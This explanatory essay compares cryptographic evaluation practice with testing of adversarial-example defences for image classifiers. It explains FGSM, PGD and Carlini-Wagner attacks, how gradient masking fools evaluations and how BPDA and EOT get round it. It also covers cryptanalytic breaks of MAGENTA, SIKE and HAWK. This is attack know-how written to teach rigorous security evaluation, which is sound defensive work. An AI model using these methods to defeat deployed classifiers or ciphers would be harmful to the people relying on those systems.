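# Would cryptographic testing have caught gradient-masking defences for image classifiers before publication?

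## How cryptographers test a scheme, and what gradient masking is

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "panda" or "stop sign". In 2013 researchers showed that slight changes to the pixels, often too small to see, can make an accurate classifier return a wrong label. Many proposed defences followed, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) found that most papers proposing one were soon shown to be incorrect. One recurring cause was gradient masking. The standard attacks compute a gradient, which lists how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's error, and use it to alter the image. Some defences spoiled the gradient without fixing the underlying weakness, so the attacks failed and the defences looked strong.

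Cryptography, the study of how to protect information against an adversary, has a much longer history of designers who overrated their own work, and cryptographers have developed habits for catching this early. The question is whether those habits would have exposed the classifier defences of 2015 to 2018 before publication.

### The enemy knows the system

In January 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, published *La cryptographie militaire*, an article on how armies should encrypt their telegrams. He describes an encrypted dispatch that reached the French war ministry during the Russo-Turkish war, when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister didn't know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try without it, and a few hours later the officer had the full text. Kerckhoffs was astonished that professors still recommended wartime use of systems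 that an experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour.

Kerckhoffs listed six conditions for a military cipher. Three concern convenience (it must suit the telegraph, be portable and be easy to use), and nobody disputed those. The second condition now carries his name. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) translates it as saying that the system "must not require secrecy" and that the enemy can steal it "without causing trouble". By secrecy Kerckhoffs meant the material part of the system, such as tables, codebooks and machines. The key, a short piece of information that the correspondents can change at will, stays secret. He argued that equipment that passes through many hands is at risk in every engagement, and on that ground alone he condemned the codebook that the French army was then using. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring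 countries could copy if they liked.

The American mathematician Claude Shannon gave the idea its modern form in 1949. His paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used", which cryptographers have shortened into Shannon's maxim. He expected the objection that a real codebreaker often does not know which system is in use, and he gave two replies. First, if the enemy is unsure which of three ciphers produced a message, one can treat the choice of cipher as part of the key and assign each a probability, so the theory already covers that case. Second, the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe", and it is realistic in the long run because enemies do find out which system is in use.

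In *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, Katz and Lindell repeat the practical argument that a short key is easier to hide and to replace than a program thousands of times longer. They go further and say designers should publish the algorithm. They argue that a good scheme is very hard to build, so confidence should rise only when experts other than the designers have studied it at length and found no weakness.

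### Attack models, and one game played through

Knowing the design still leaves open what the attacker can do with the running system. Cryptographers sort the possibilities into attack models, which Katz and Lindell list in rising order of severity:

- In a *ciphertext-only attack* the attacker sees encrypted messages and nothing else.
- In a *known-plaintext attack* the attacker also holds some messages together with their encryptions under the same key. This happens easily: two parties may open every exchange with the same greeting, or a company may encrypt its quarterly results and publish them a week later.
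- In a *chosen-plaintext attack* the attacker picks messages and obtains their encryptions.
- In an *adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack* the attacker can also submit encrypted messages and obtain their decryptions, choosing each one in the light of earlier answers. Only the ciphertext under attack is off limits, a condition that Wu, in *Cryptographic Definitions*, writes into the rules.

The last two are useful because a scheme that survives a powerful attacker also survives a weaker one, though they may look artificial, since few people decrypt whatever a stranger sends them. Cryptographers state them as games, and the course handout *Formal Models for Cryptography* has a simple example. Suppose someone encrypts one-word answers by feeding each word straight into a good block cipher, an algorithm that scrambles a fixed-size block of data under a key. The game runs as follows.

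1. A referee draws a secret key and tosses a coin. The attacker receives a sealed device that encrypts any message under that key.
2. The attacker names two messages of equal length, here "Yes" and "No", each padded to a full block.
3. The referee encrypts "Yes" if the coin showed heads and "No" if it showed tails, and hands over the result.
4. The attacker feeds "Yes" into the device. If the output matches the referee's ciphertext, the coin showed heads; otherwise it showed tails.

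This attacker wins every time. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the handout defines the attacker's *advantage* as the distance between the probability of winning and ½. Here the advantage is ½, the largest possible value, although nobody has found a flaw in the block cipher. The system fails because it uses the cipher in a way that always produces the same ciphertext for the same message.

The usual fix is to add fresh randomness. In counter mode, one of the constructions in Wu's notes, the sender draws a random starting value for each message, uses the block cipher to turn it into a stream of random-looking bits, and combines those bits with the message. Two encryptions of "Yes" now differ, so the attacker learns nothing from the comparison in step 4. But counter mode is still insecure in the next stronger model, where the attacker may request decryptions of altered ciphertexts. Flipping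 one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message, so the attacker can flip a bit, ask for the decryption, and flip that bit back in the result to recover the message. Calling a scheme "secure" therefore means little without naming the model.

Katz and Lindell give every security definition the same form, in which a scheme is "secure if no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". The definition limits the attacker's power, meaning access and computing time, but assumes nothing about strategy. They call this the arbitrary adversary principle and defend it by pointing out that attempts to foresee how attackers will proceed have repeatedly failed.

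### Five requirements

Much of this practice fits into five requirements. They are a summary for comparing the two fields, and no standards body has issued them.

1. The attacker knows the full design.
2. The attack targets the whole system, and the attacker devises it after the designers have finished.
3. The claim is precise enough for someone to refute.
4. A proof or a reduction supports the claim, where one is possible.
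5. Outsiders get time and a reason to attack.

The first comes from Kerckhoffs and Shannon. The "Yes" or "No" game illustrates the second, because a test of the block cipher alone would have found nothing wrong. The same thing happened with real smart cards. Cryptographers had proved certain encryption schemes secure, but after manufacturers put them on cards, attackers recovered the key from fluctuations in the card's power consumption. Ordinary software testing does not help much here. Boneh and Shoup (2016), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, warn that one programming error can undo the most secure system and that no amount of unit testing will reveal the hole. Unit tests check that a program does what its author intended on inputs the author thought of, but an attacker studies the finished construction to find inputs the author missed.

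Secure encryption is hard to define precisely. Katz and Lindell report asking many students to define it. A common first answer is that no attacker can find the key, but a cipher that ignores its key and sends the message unchanged meets that definition. The next answer is that no attacker can recover the whole message, but a scheme could meet that definition and still reveal 90% of an employment contract, including the salary. A workable definition must require that the attacker learn nothing computable about the message, and it must specify the attack model.

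A reduction is a proof that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve a problem that experts believe to be hard. It lets people base their trust in a new design on an old, well-studied problem. Some useful schemes have no reduction, which is why the fourth requirement is qualified and the fifth exists. Some published schemes without proofs were broken within days, and others were broken years after people began to rely on them.

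Some of these requirements take much more work than others. Stating a claim precisely and disclosing the design require careful writing. Seriously attacking one's own finished system requires skilled labour and a willingness to see it fail. Outside scrutiny depends on other people's time, and the designer cannot hurry it.

### Adversarial examples, budgets and robust accuracy

For classifiers, the "specified break" is a wrong label. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier mislabels it. The limit is called the *perturbation budget*, usually written ε, and it has to be defined using some measure of distance. Most papers use one of two measures. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to a tenth of the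 full range. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance between two images treated as lists of numbers, so a budget allows large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many.

Neither measure matches human perception well, and a real attacker would not stay within limits set by either. Carlini and colleagues concede this, but defend such budgets because they are exact and because a classifier that fails within a small ℓ∞ budget will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic conditions. They also insist that researchers who attack a defence keep to its stated terms. Breaking a defence outside its declared budget is informative but does not refute its claim.

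*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly when the attacker may make any change within the budget. To compute it exactly, one would have to find the worst permitted version of every image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the underlying problem as

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

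θ is the network's weights, x is an image, y is its true label, S is the set of permitted changes and δ is one of them. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and E is the average over images. The attacker chooses δ to reach the inner maximum, and the defender chooses θ to reach the outer minimum. Evaluators usually can't compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so they run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. A better attack might have fooled the network on more images, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack can put that bound far too high.

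Random testing can't replace adversarial testing, because an adversary searches for the rare failures that random trials are likely to miss. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

### The three standard attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It takes one step:

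x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel brightens. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. The reasoning behind the method starts from a linear model, which multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, moving every pixel by ε in the harmful direction shifts the total by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though the change to each pixel stays fixed. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, so changing each by 0.25 shifts the total by 196m, while the same change to one typical pixel shifts it by 0.25m. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, and their results supported this. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a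 collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a simple classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images and a stronger network misclassified 89.4%.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step with a smaller stride:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

PGD recomputes the gradient at each new point xₜ, moves by α, and then applies the projection Π, which brings the result back inside the budget if needed. This lets PGD follow a curved path, whereas FGSM makes its whole move using the first gradient. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD many times from random starting points inside the budget. For a handful of test images, they ran 100,000 restarts each. The final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers, which they took as evidence that PGD finds about as high a loss as any gradient-following attack could.

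The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for the most damage; Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, look for the smallest change that does the job. The ℓ2 version, as the manual of the software library *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) sets it out, minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), with ℓ(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′) + κ, 0 )

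The first term is the squared distance from the original image. In the second, Zᵢ is the network's raw score for label i (its *logit*) and t is the wrong label that the attacker wants. This term falls to zero once t's score exceeds every other label's by at least κ. A larger κ gives a more confident mistake, which helps when the attacker wants an image made on one network to fool another. The constant c sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeds with c below 0.1, and that above 1 it always succeeds but finds worse examples, so the attack searches for a good value by repeatedly halving the search range. To calculate robust accuracy, an evaluator counts the images for which the nearest adversarial example found lies outside the budget.

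This attack uses raw scores, whereas most attacks of the time used a loss computed after the softmax, the final step that converts scores into probabilities. When the network is almost certain, the softmax flattens out and the gradient shrinks towards zero, but the raw scores keep their slope. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, gives the switch to raw scores and the search for c as the reasons this attack needs smaller perturbations than earlier ones.

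Attackers also differ in what they know. In a *white-box attack*, they know the classifier and the defence, including the weights. In a *black-box attack*, they use only the model's answers, or build examples on a substitute model and hope that these also fool the target. An *oblivious attack* is designed for the undefended classifier and ignores the defence, while an *adaptive attack* is designed around the finished defence after studying it. To meet requirements 1 and 2, a test must use a white-box adaptive attack. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying the oblivious attacker at all. An earlier paper by Carlini and Wagner had included one only to show that some defences failed even that test. They later regretted not making this purpose explicit and asked others not to cite the paper to justify the practice.

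### Gradient masking in one variable

*Gradient masking* means that a defence leaves attackers without useful gradients even though adversarial examples still exist. A toy classifier that takes a single pixel as input shows how this can happen.

Let the pixel's brightness x run from 0 to 1, and let the classifier be correct whenever the margin, 0.65 − x, is positive. The original image has x = 0.50, so its margin is 0.15 and the classifier is correct. The attacker can change x by at most 0.20. The margin falls linearly as x rises, so the gradient of the loss is positive. FGSM therefore increases x by the full 0.20, to 0.70, where the margin is −0.05 and the classifier is wrong.

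Now suppose a defence rounds x to the nearest tenth before it reaches the classifier. This turns the graph of the margin against x from a sloping line into a staircase. The graph is flat around x = 0.50, since everything between 0.45 and 0.55 rounds to 0.5. The gradient there is zero, so FGSM returns the original image. PGD, if started from the original image, also computes a zero gradient at every step and never moves. An evaluator who runs both attacks will record a robust accuracy of 100%.

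Rounding has not made the classifier safer. At x = 0.70 the rounded value is 0.7 and the answer is still wrong. The boundary has not moved either, because rounding switches from 0.6 to 0.7 at x = 0.65, exactly where the undefended classifier went wrong. An attacker who knows about the rounding can easily get around it in several ways. One is to ignore gradients and try different values of x. Another is to compute the attack on the classifier without rounding and submit the result to the one with it. A third is to keep the rounding but treat it as absent only when calculating the gradient, which is the idea behind the later method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

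A random starting point would also break this toy example, since one start in eight would land between 0.65 and 0.70. This rarely works on real images. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, random noise has on average no component along any fixed direction, so in hundreds of dimensions it mostly misses the direction that causes misclassification.

A flat loss is only one form of masking. A defence can also leave a small dent in the loss around each image, so that the gradient is nonzero but points the wrong way. In the toy example, FGSM would then step left to 0.30 and fail. Training can produce such dents unintentionally. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples and saw its error rate under FGSM fall from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they tested it with the same attack they had trained it on. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) records a later finding that networks trained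 this way withstood white-box attacks better than black-box ones. A sound defence would not show this pattern, because a white-box attacker knows strictly more. Researchers traced the result to masking, which an attacker could get round by taking a small random step before the gradient step.

Mądry and colleagues tried to make such evaluations more rigorous by proposing security against any "first-order adversary", meaning any attacker who relies on gradients. They likened this to cryptography's attacker with limited computing time. The comparison is limited, because restricting attackers to gradients restricts their method, which the arbitrary adversary principle rules out, whereas a limit on computing time leaves them free to use any method. A defence that masks gradients can therefore resist every attacker who follows them and still fail against someone who tries a few values by hand.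 Mądry and colleagues claimed only that they had found no better points for the attacker by first-order means, and they acknowledged that isolated ones might exist. They also published their code and invited the public to attack two of their networks, which put requirement 5 into practice.

### A cipher has a key, and a disclosed classifier has none

The comparison between the fields has one serious flaw. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the enemy may know everything about a cipher except the key, so security depends on keeping the key secret. An ordinary classifier has no secret left once its weights are disclosed. Shannon considered the equivalent case for ciphers, a system with only one possible key, and wrote, "Such a system has no secrecy." In that case, the person deciphering and the enemy have the same information.

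The lack of a key does not make white-box testing unfair to classifiers or exempt them from cryptographic standards. A classifier's task is to give right answers, not to keep a message secret, so it does not need a key to succeed. If no adversarial example exists within the budget, full disclosure does no harm. Cryptography also has keyless objects, such as collision-resistant hash functions. Wu defines these as functions that map long strings to shorter ones in such a way that no efficient attacker can find two inputs with the same output. Such pairs must exist, because there are more inputs than outputs. The function is public, and its security rests wholly on the difficulty of finding a pair.

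Similarly, a masked classifier has bad inputs that the standard search fails to find. If they were hard for every efficient attacker to find, masking would be a respectable defence. The designer of a hash function has to defend that claim against all methods, over years of public attack, whereas designers of masked classifiers had usually defended it against one family of methods, often without realising they were making it.

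Defenders can also add a secret. Carlini and colleagues accept this if the defender can easily replace the secret and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh random choices for each image are acceptable, provided that the attacker knows how the defence draws them. (Attackers respond to such randomness by averaging gradients over many draws, which is called Expectation over Transformation, or EOT.) Adding the same random vector to every output fails the second condition, because anyone can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A network's trained weights also make a poor secret, because replacing them means retraining the network, and an attacker may not need them, since adversarial examples built on a substitute model often fool the original too.

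### What "before publication" can mean

A machine-learning paper becomes public in stages, often months apart. The authors post a *preprint*, a manuscript that anyone can read and build on. A conference sends the paper to reviewers and announces its *acceptance*. The *conference* itself takes place later, with a talk and an official version in the proceedings. An attack that appears between acceptance and the conference comes before publication only if publication is dated from the conference.

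Which requirements could have helped depends on whether "publication" means the preprint or the paper's acceptance. Before the preprint, normally only the authors and their colleagues have the design. They can assume a fully informed attacker, state an exact claim and attack their own finished system, but outsiders cannot test it yet. Between preprint and acceptance, reviewers can demand tests and outsiders can run them. Cryptographers largely avoid the problem by publishing a scheme so that outside testing can begin, and they aim to find its flaws before people rely on it.

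The available tools also changed quickly. At the start of 2015 an evaluator had FGSM and an older optimisation method, L-BFGS, that was slow but reliable. Versions of FGSM with many steps arrived in 2016, and the Carlini-Wagner attack in August of that year. The PGD paper followed in June 2017, and the guide by Carlini and colleagues, with its checklist of common mistakes, did not appear until February 2019. A reviewer in 2015 could not have asked an author to run PGD by name, but could have asked how someone who knew about the defence would try to get round it, since Kerckhoffs had put that question to the French army in 1883.

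## MAGENTA, SIKE and HAWK: schemes broken during public competitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets many of the cryptographic standards used in software worldwide, and since 1997 it has chosen several of them by open competition. Teams submit designs, NIST publishes them, and anyone may attack them, usually for years, before NIST picks winners. The candidates that failed include MAGENTA in 1998, SIKE in 2022 and HAWK in 2026. Their histories show roughly what open attack catches and how long it takes.

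### What NIST asked of designers

Each team had to submit a full specification, a statement of the strength it expected, an analysis of the design against known attacks, and reference code (a plain implementation that outsiders can run). In the later competitions, for schemes meant to resist quantum computers, NIST also set numerical strength requirements. At the lowest level, an attack must require at least 2¹⁴³ gates (elementary logical operations). For signature schemes, NIST also specified what access the attacker has. Someone who can get any messages they choose signed must still be unable to forge a signature on a new one.

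Such rules produce claims that an outsider can refute. HAWK's designers estimated that recovering a key would take 2¹⁵⁰ gates for HAWK-512 and 2²⁸⁸ for the larger HAWK-1024. They also specified a deliberately weak version, HAWK-256, for attackers to practise on. The designers of Rijndael, which won the 1998 contest, described the best known attack on their own cipher. According to Lucks, in *Attacking Seven Rounds of Rijndael under 192-bit and 256-bit Keys*, that attack was faster than trying every 128-bit key if the cipher ran for six rounds or fewer, instead of the full ten. Lucks extended the attack to seven rounds for longer keys.

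### MAGENTA fell on the day of its presentation

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) competition drew fifteen candidates. According to Citizendium's *MAGENTA (cipher)*, all but Deutsche Telekom's MAGENTA were public before the first conference. Attendees first saw MAGENTA when it was presented there on 20 August 1998. *Cryptanalysis of Magenta* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998), a note bearing the same date, describes an attack on it. Bruce Schneier, one of the note's six authors, was a designer of the rival candidate Twofish, so he had a reason to look hard. In *Twofish News*, Schneier (1998) told a mailing list that they had written the paper at the conference, within hours.

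MAGENTA splits each 128-bit block into two halves. In every round it puts one half and part of the key through a scrambling function, E, and combines the output with the other half, after which the halves change roles. The 128-bit key also consists of two halves, K1 and K2, and the six rounds use them in the order K1, K1, K2, K2, K1, K1. The attack exploits that order:

1. The attacker guesses K1. It has 2⁶⁴ possible values, against 2¹²⁸ for the whole key.
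2. Using the guess, the attacker computes forwards through rounds 1 and 2 from the message, and backwards through rounds 6 and 5 from its encryption. Only the two middle rounds remain, and both use K2.
3. The attacker chooses a second message which, if the guess is right, sends the same half-block into E in round 3. E then has the same input and the same unknown key both times, so the two outputs must agree. Comparing the block before round 3 with the block after round 4 reveals both outputs.
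4. If they disagree, the guess was wrong. A wrong guess passes by luck about once in 2⁶⁴ tries, so only a few survive the whole search, and one more trial encryption weeds them out.

This attack takes 2⁶⁴ chosen plaintexts and 2⁶⁴ steps of analysis. Biham and colleagues also gave a version for an attacker who can't choose the messages. Among 2³³ known messages there are about 2⁶⁵ pairs, so one or two pairs should share the required 64-bit half by chance. Checking all 2³³ messages for each of the 2⁶⁴ guesses takes 2⁹⁷ steps.

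The order of the keys is the same forwards and backwards, which also makes encryption and decryption the same operation apart from the order of the two halves. Anyone who can get texts encrypted can therefore decrypt a message by swapping its halves, having the result encrypted, and swapping the halves again.

Neither weakness depends on what E does. MAGENTA's designers had run statistical tests and considered differential and linear cryptanalysis, the standard techniques of the time, but these didn't expose the problem with the key order. In the terms used for classifier defences, the designers had tried the standard attacks and the six cryptographers mounted an adaptive one. The cryptographers worked it out in part of a day from a slide showing the key order and the presenter's answers to their questions. A designer who had seriously tried to break the finished cipher would have had a good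 chance of finding the same problem before the conference.

### Why an attack nobody can run still counts as a break

This attack was not a practical way to read Deutsche Telekom's traffic. The victim would have to encrypt 2⁶⁴ chosen messages of 16 bytes each, almost 300 billion gigabytes in total. The version with fewer messages would take about five billion years at a trillion steps a second.

Cryptographers still counted MAGENTA as broken, because an attack only has to beat exhaustive search (trying every key) to break a cipher. A designer who offers a 128-bit key implicitly claims that no attack does much better than 2¹²⁸ trials, and an attack that needs only 2⁹⁷ refutes that claim. Like measured robust accuracy, the work required by the best known attack is only an upper bound. Later attackers can lower it, but nobody can raise it without changing the design. A competition also has other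 entrants, so there is little reason to keep a cipher whose designers have already misjudged its strength.

The same convention applies to newer schemes. In July 2023, Smith-Tone (2023) pointed out in *OFFICIAL COMMENT* that brute force against 3WISE, a new signature scheme, would take about 2¹³¹ gates, while the rules required 2¹⁴³. Both figures are far beyond what anyone can compute. The submitter agreed that the scheme was insecure and left it in the competition only in the hope that people would learn from studying it.

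An attack on a weakened version of a scheme, however, doesn't break the scheme. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on seven of the ten rounds of AES that runs 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. It needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen plaintexts and doesn't reach the full cipher, so AES remains unbroken and its security margin is now known more precisely.

If machine-learning researchers used the cryptographers' convention, a defence that claimed 90% robust accuracy would count as broken as soon as someone measured 60%, even if 60% was better than no defence.

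### SIKE and a theorem from 1997

SIKE was a method for two parties to agree on a secret key over a public line. It was built on SIDH, a protocol that David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011. The secrets in SIDH are isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves (sets of points that satisfy a cubic equation and have a rule for adding them). Nobody knows an efficient way to find the map given only the curve at each end. But to arrive at the same key, each party must also publish where their secret map sends certain agreed points. Onuki (2022) explains in *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について* that the key-recovery attack on SIDH needs these extra points and does not solve the problem of finding the map from the curves alone.

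Sutherland (2022) notes in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* that those points "have always been a concern" to specialists. Other researchers had used them to attack variants with lopsided parameters, but SIKE's own parameters seemed safe. The best general attack on SIKE took roughly the fourth root of p steps, where p is the prime that sets the size of the system. In the smallest version p has 434 bits, so the attack would take about 2¹⁰⁸ steps.

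Castryck and Decru (2023), in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, cut the time needed to break SIKE to minutes by recovering the key piece by piece. The secret is a number written in base 3. The attacker guesses its next digit or two and uses the published points to set up a walk that starts from a pair of elliptic curves and passes through a series of two-dimensional surfaces. On Sutherland's figures, only about 10/p of the surfaces that such a walk could reach split back into a pair of curves, and p has more than 130 decimal digits. By a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, a correct guess makes the walk end on one of these rare surfaces, whereas a wrong guess almost never does. The attacker tests for the split by checking whether one determinant is zero, and if it is, keeps the digits and moves on to the next.

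According to Onuki's list, the first implementation of the attack broke the smallest version in 62 minutes and the largest, which aimed at NIST's highest security level, in 20 hours and 37 minutes. It also took six minutes to solve a reduced version for which Microsoft had offered a $50,000 prize. In the paper published in 2023, breaking the smallest full version takes about ten minutes on a single processor core.

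NIST promoted SIKE to the fourth round of its competition on 5 July 2022, according to Castryck and Decru's conference slides. The two posted their attack online on 30 July (Pope 2022, *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*). Reviewers had suspected the right component but had not connected it with a result about genus-two curves that predated SIDH by fourteen years. Just before posting, Castryck and Decru learned that another pair of researchers had begun to pursue related ideas.

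SIKE's designers had no obvious reason to do anything differently before publishing. The design was public, the claims were exact, and experts had time to attack it and the offer of a cash prize for breaking it. The designers also supported their claims with an argument based on a problem believed to be hard, but the problem turned out to be easy.

### HAWK and the 60-hour attack

HAWK is a digital signature scheme in which the holder of a secret key signs messages and anyone can check the signatures with a public key. Its designers presented it in December 2022. On 14 May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed it among the candidates that had advanced. NIST still had doubts about HAWK's security assumptions, which a passage quoted in the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp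 Candidates* (2026) describes as "relatively novel" and in need of fuller understanding.

The next attack, which four researchers described on 25 June, was wrong. It would have recovered HAWK keys efficiently if four unproven assumptions had held. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes spending 48 hours and perhaps a few hundred prompts to AI models on implementing it. The method succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at a toy size and in none of 51 at double that size. Saarinen traced the failure to the fourth assumption and published the result on 5 July, an example of public scrutiny testing an attack as well as a scheme.

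The successful attack came out on 28 July. HAWK starts from the simplest lattice, the grid of points with whole-number coordinates, and disguises it by describing it along skewed directions. The public key records the lengths and angles of those directions, and the secret key is a tidy description of the same grid. For HAWK-512, the best known attack searched for short vectors in blocks of 452 dimensions, and the computation needed for such a search grows exponentially with the dimension.

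Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, compute a second, smaller lattice from the public key. Its shortest vectors encode a hidden symmetry of the original lattice, which can be used to recover a working key. For HAWK-512, finding these vectors takes searches in only 257 dimensions. By a common rule of thumb, one search in β dimensions takes 2 to the power 0.292β operations, so each search drops from 2¹³² operations to 2⁷⁵. The whole attack, counted in gates, falls from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for HAWK-512 and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024.

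Those totals are still impractical. But Straznickas and Weis also ran the attack on two keys of the practice version, HAWK-256, and recovered both within hours on a 96-core server. They used the designers' reference code to confirm that the recovered keys produced valid signatures. The submission package that NIST requires had included the claimed security level they were trying to beat, the practice version they attacked and the code they used to check the result.

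An AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, did most of the mathematics. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model used about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing and worked with one researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in lattices. Several copies of the model ran in parallel. One rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to use it.

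Most parts of the attack already existed, some of them in the HAWK team's own papers. *Hawk* (Pulles, 2025), a talk at a NIST conference ten months earlier, was subtitled "Having Automorphisms Weakens Key", an automorphism being a symmetry of this kind. It was not yet known whether an attacker could find one. Earlier attacks in this line had all relied on complex conjugation, a symmetry of the underlying number system, while the new attack uses another symmetry that had been available all along. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week.

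Anthropic had sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. They withdrew the scheme on 29 July after confirming that the attack roughly halves the block size an attacker needs (The Hacker News, 2026). Larger keys would restore the lost strength but reduce HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction.

### Published first, broken later

MAGENTA was broken hours after it became public, HAWK after more than three and a half years, and the protocol inside SIKE after eleven years. All three attacks relied on the published design, so they could only come after publication. The competitions prevented the schemes from being adopted. NIST standardised none of the three, and Anthropic could publish the HAWK attack in full because nobody depended on HAWK.

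Public review does not always prevent the adoption of a weak scheme. On 5 December 2026, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. The flaws are in the mathematics and "have always existed", so every earlier review missed them. The companies say that the public faces no immediate threat and that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. They are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms because people rely on the affected systems. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how badly the algorithms are weakened. Attackers' tools changed in 2026, so a scheme's survival against earlier attackers is weaker evidence that it is secure.

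If outsiders broke a classifier defence a few months after its preprint appeared, cryptographers would say that the process had worked, provided nobody had come to rely on the defence in the meantime. Before publication, it was up to the authors to find the flaw. MAGENTA's designers could probably have found the flaw in their scheme, but SIKE's designers almost certainly could not have. HAWK's designers could not have had an AI model search for attacks for 60 hours in 2022, though a team submitting a scheme today could. The date and the difficulty of the attack therefore matter as much as the rules. If an informed attacker can find a flaw in an afternoon, the authors could have found it first.

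## Defensive distillation, 2015 to 2016

Defensive distillation was the first prominent classifier defence to fail through gradient masking. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, which they posted in November 2015 and IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, published in May 2016. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke it that July with a small modification of an attack that several of the defence's designers had written.

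### Training at one temperature and running at another

Distillation began as a way to shrink a large network into a smaller one. A *teacher* network labels each training image with a probability for every class, and a smaller network is trained on these *soft labels*. For a badly written 7, the teacher might give 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "1", so the second network also learns that the two digits look alike. Papernot and colleagues made the second network the same size as the teacher, because they wanted to resist attacks rather than compress the network. They hoped that soft labels would keep it from fitting individual images too closely, so that its answers would change less when a few pixels were altered.

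The procedure relies on a version of the softmax with an extra number T, the *temperature*:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit, or raw score, for label i, and pᵢ is the resulting probability. Ordinary networks use T = 1. A high T pulls the probabilities towards equality. The defender then does the following:

1. Train the teacher on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
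2. Run the teacher on the training images at that temperature and record its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train the second network, called the distilled network, on the soft labels at the same temperature.
4. Set T back to 1 and put the distilled network to use.

To test the result, Papernot and colleagues used the *saliency-map attack*, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. It finds the pixels that do most to promote a chosen wrong label, changes them, and repeats until the label flips or it has altered 112 values. They took 100 images from MNIST and 100 from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and aimed each image at all nine wrong labels. That made 900 attempts per network, with these success rates:

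| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. At T = 1, soft labels alone barely helped on MNIST and did nothing for CIFAR-10, which is odd given the theory. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from the temperature, which the defender resets before anyone uses the network.

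### How the gradient disappears

Papernot and colleagues differentiated the softmax and found that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature T makes every probability less sensitive to every pixel. They expected the trained weights to preserve this lower sensitivity after T returned to 1, though they wrote that this needed further formal analysis.

But the logits grow during training. The softmax divides each logit by T before computing probabilities, so the network learns to produce logits about T times larger to match its target probabilities. Carlini and Wagner (2016) found in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the absolute values of the ten logits summed to an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

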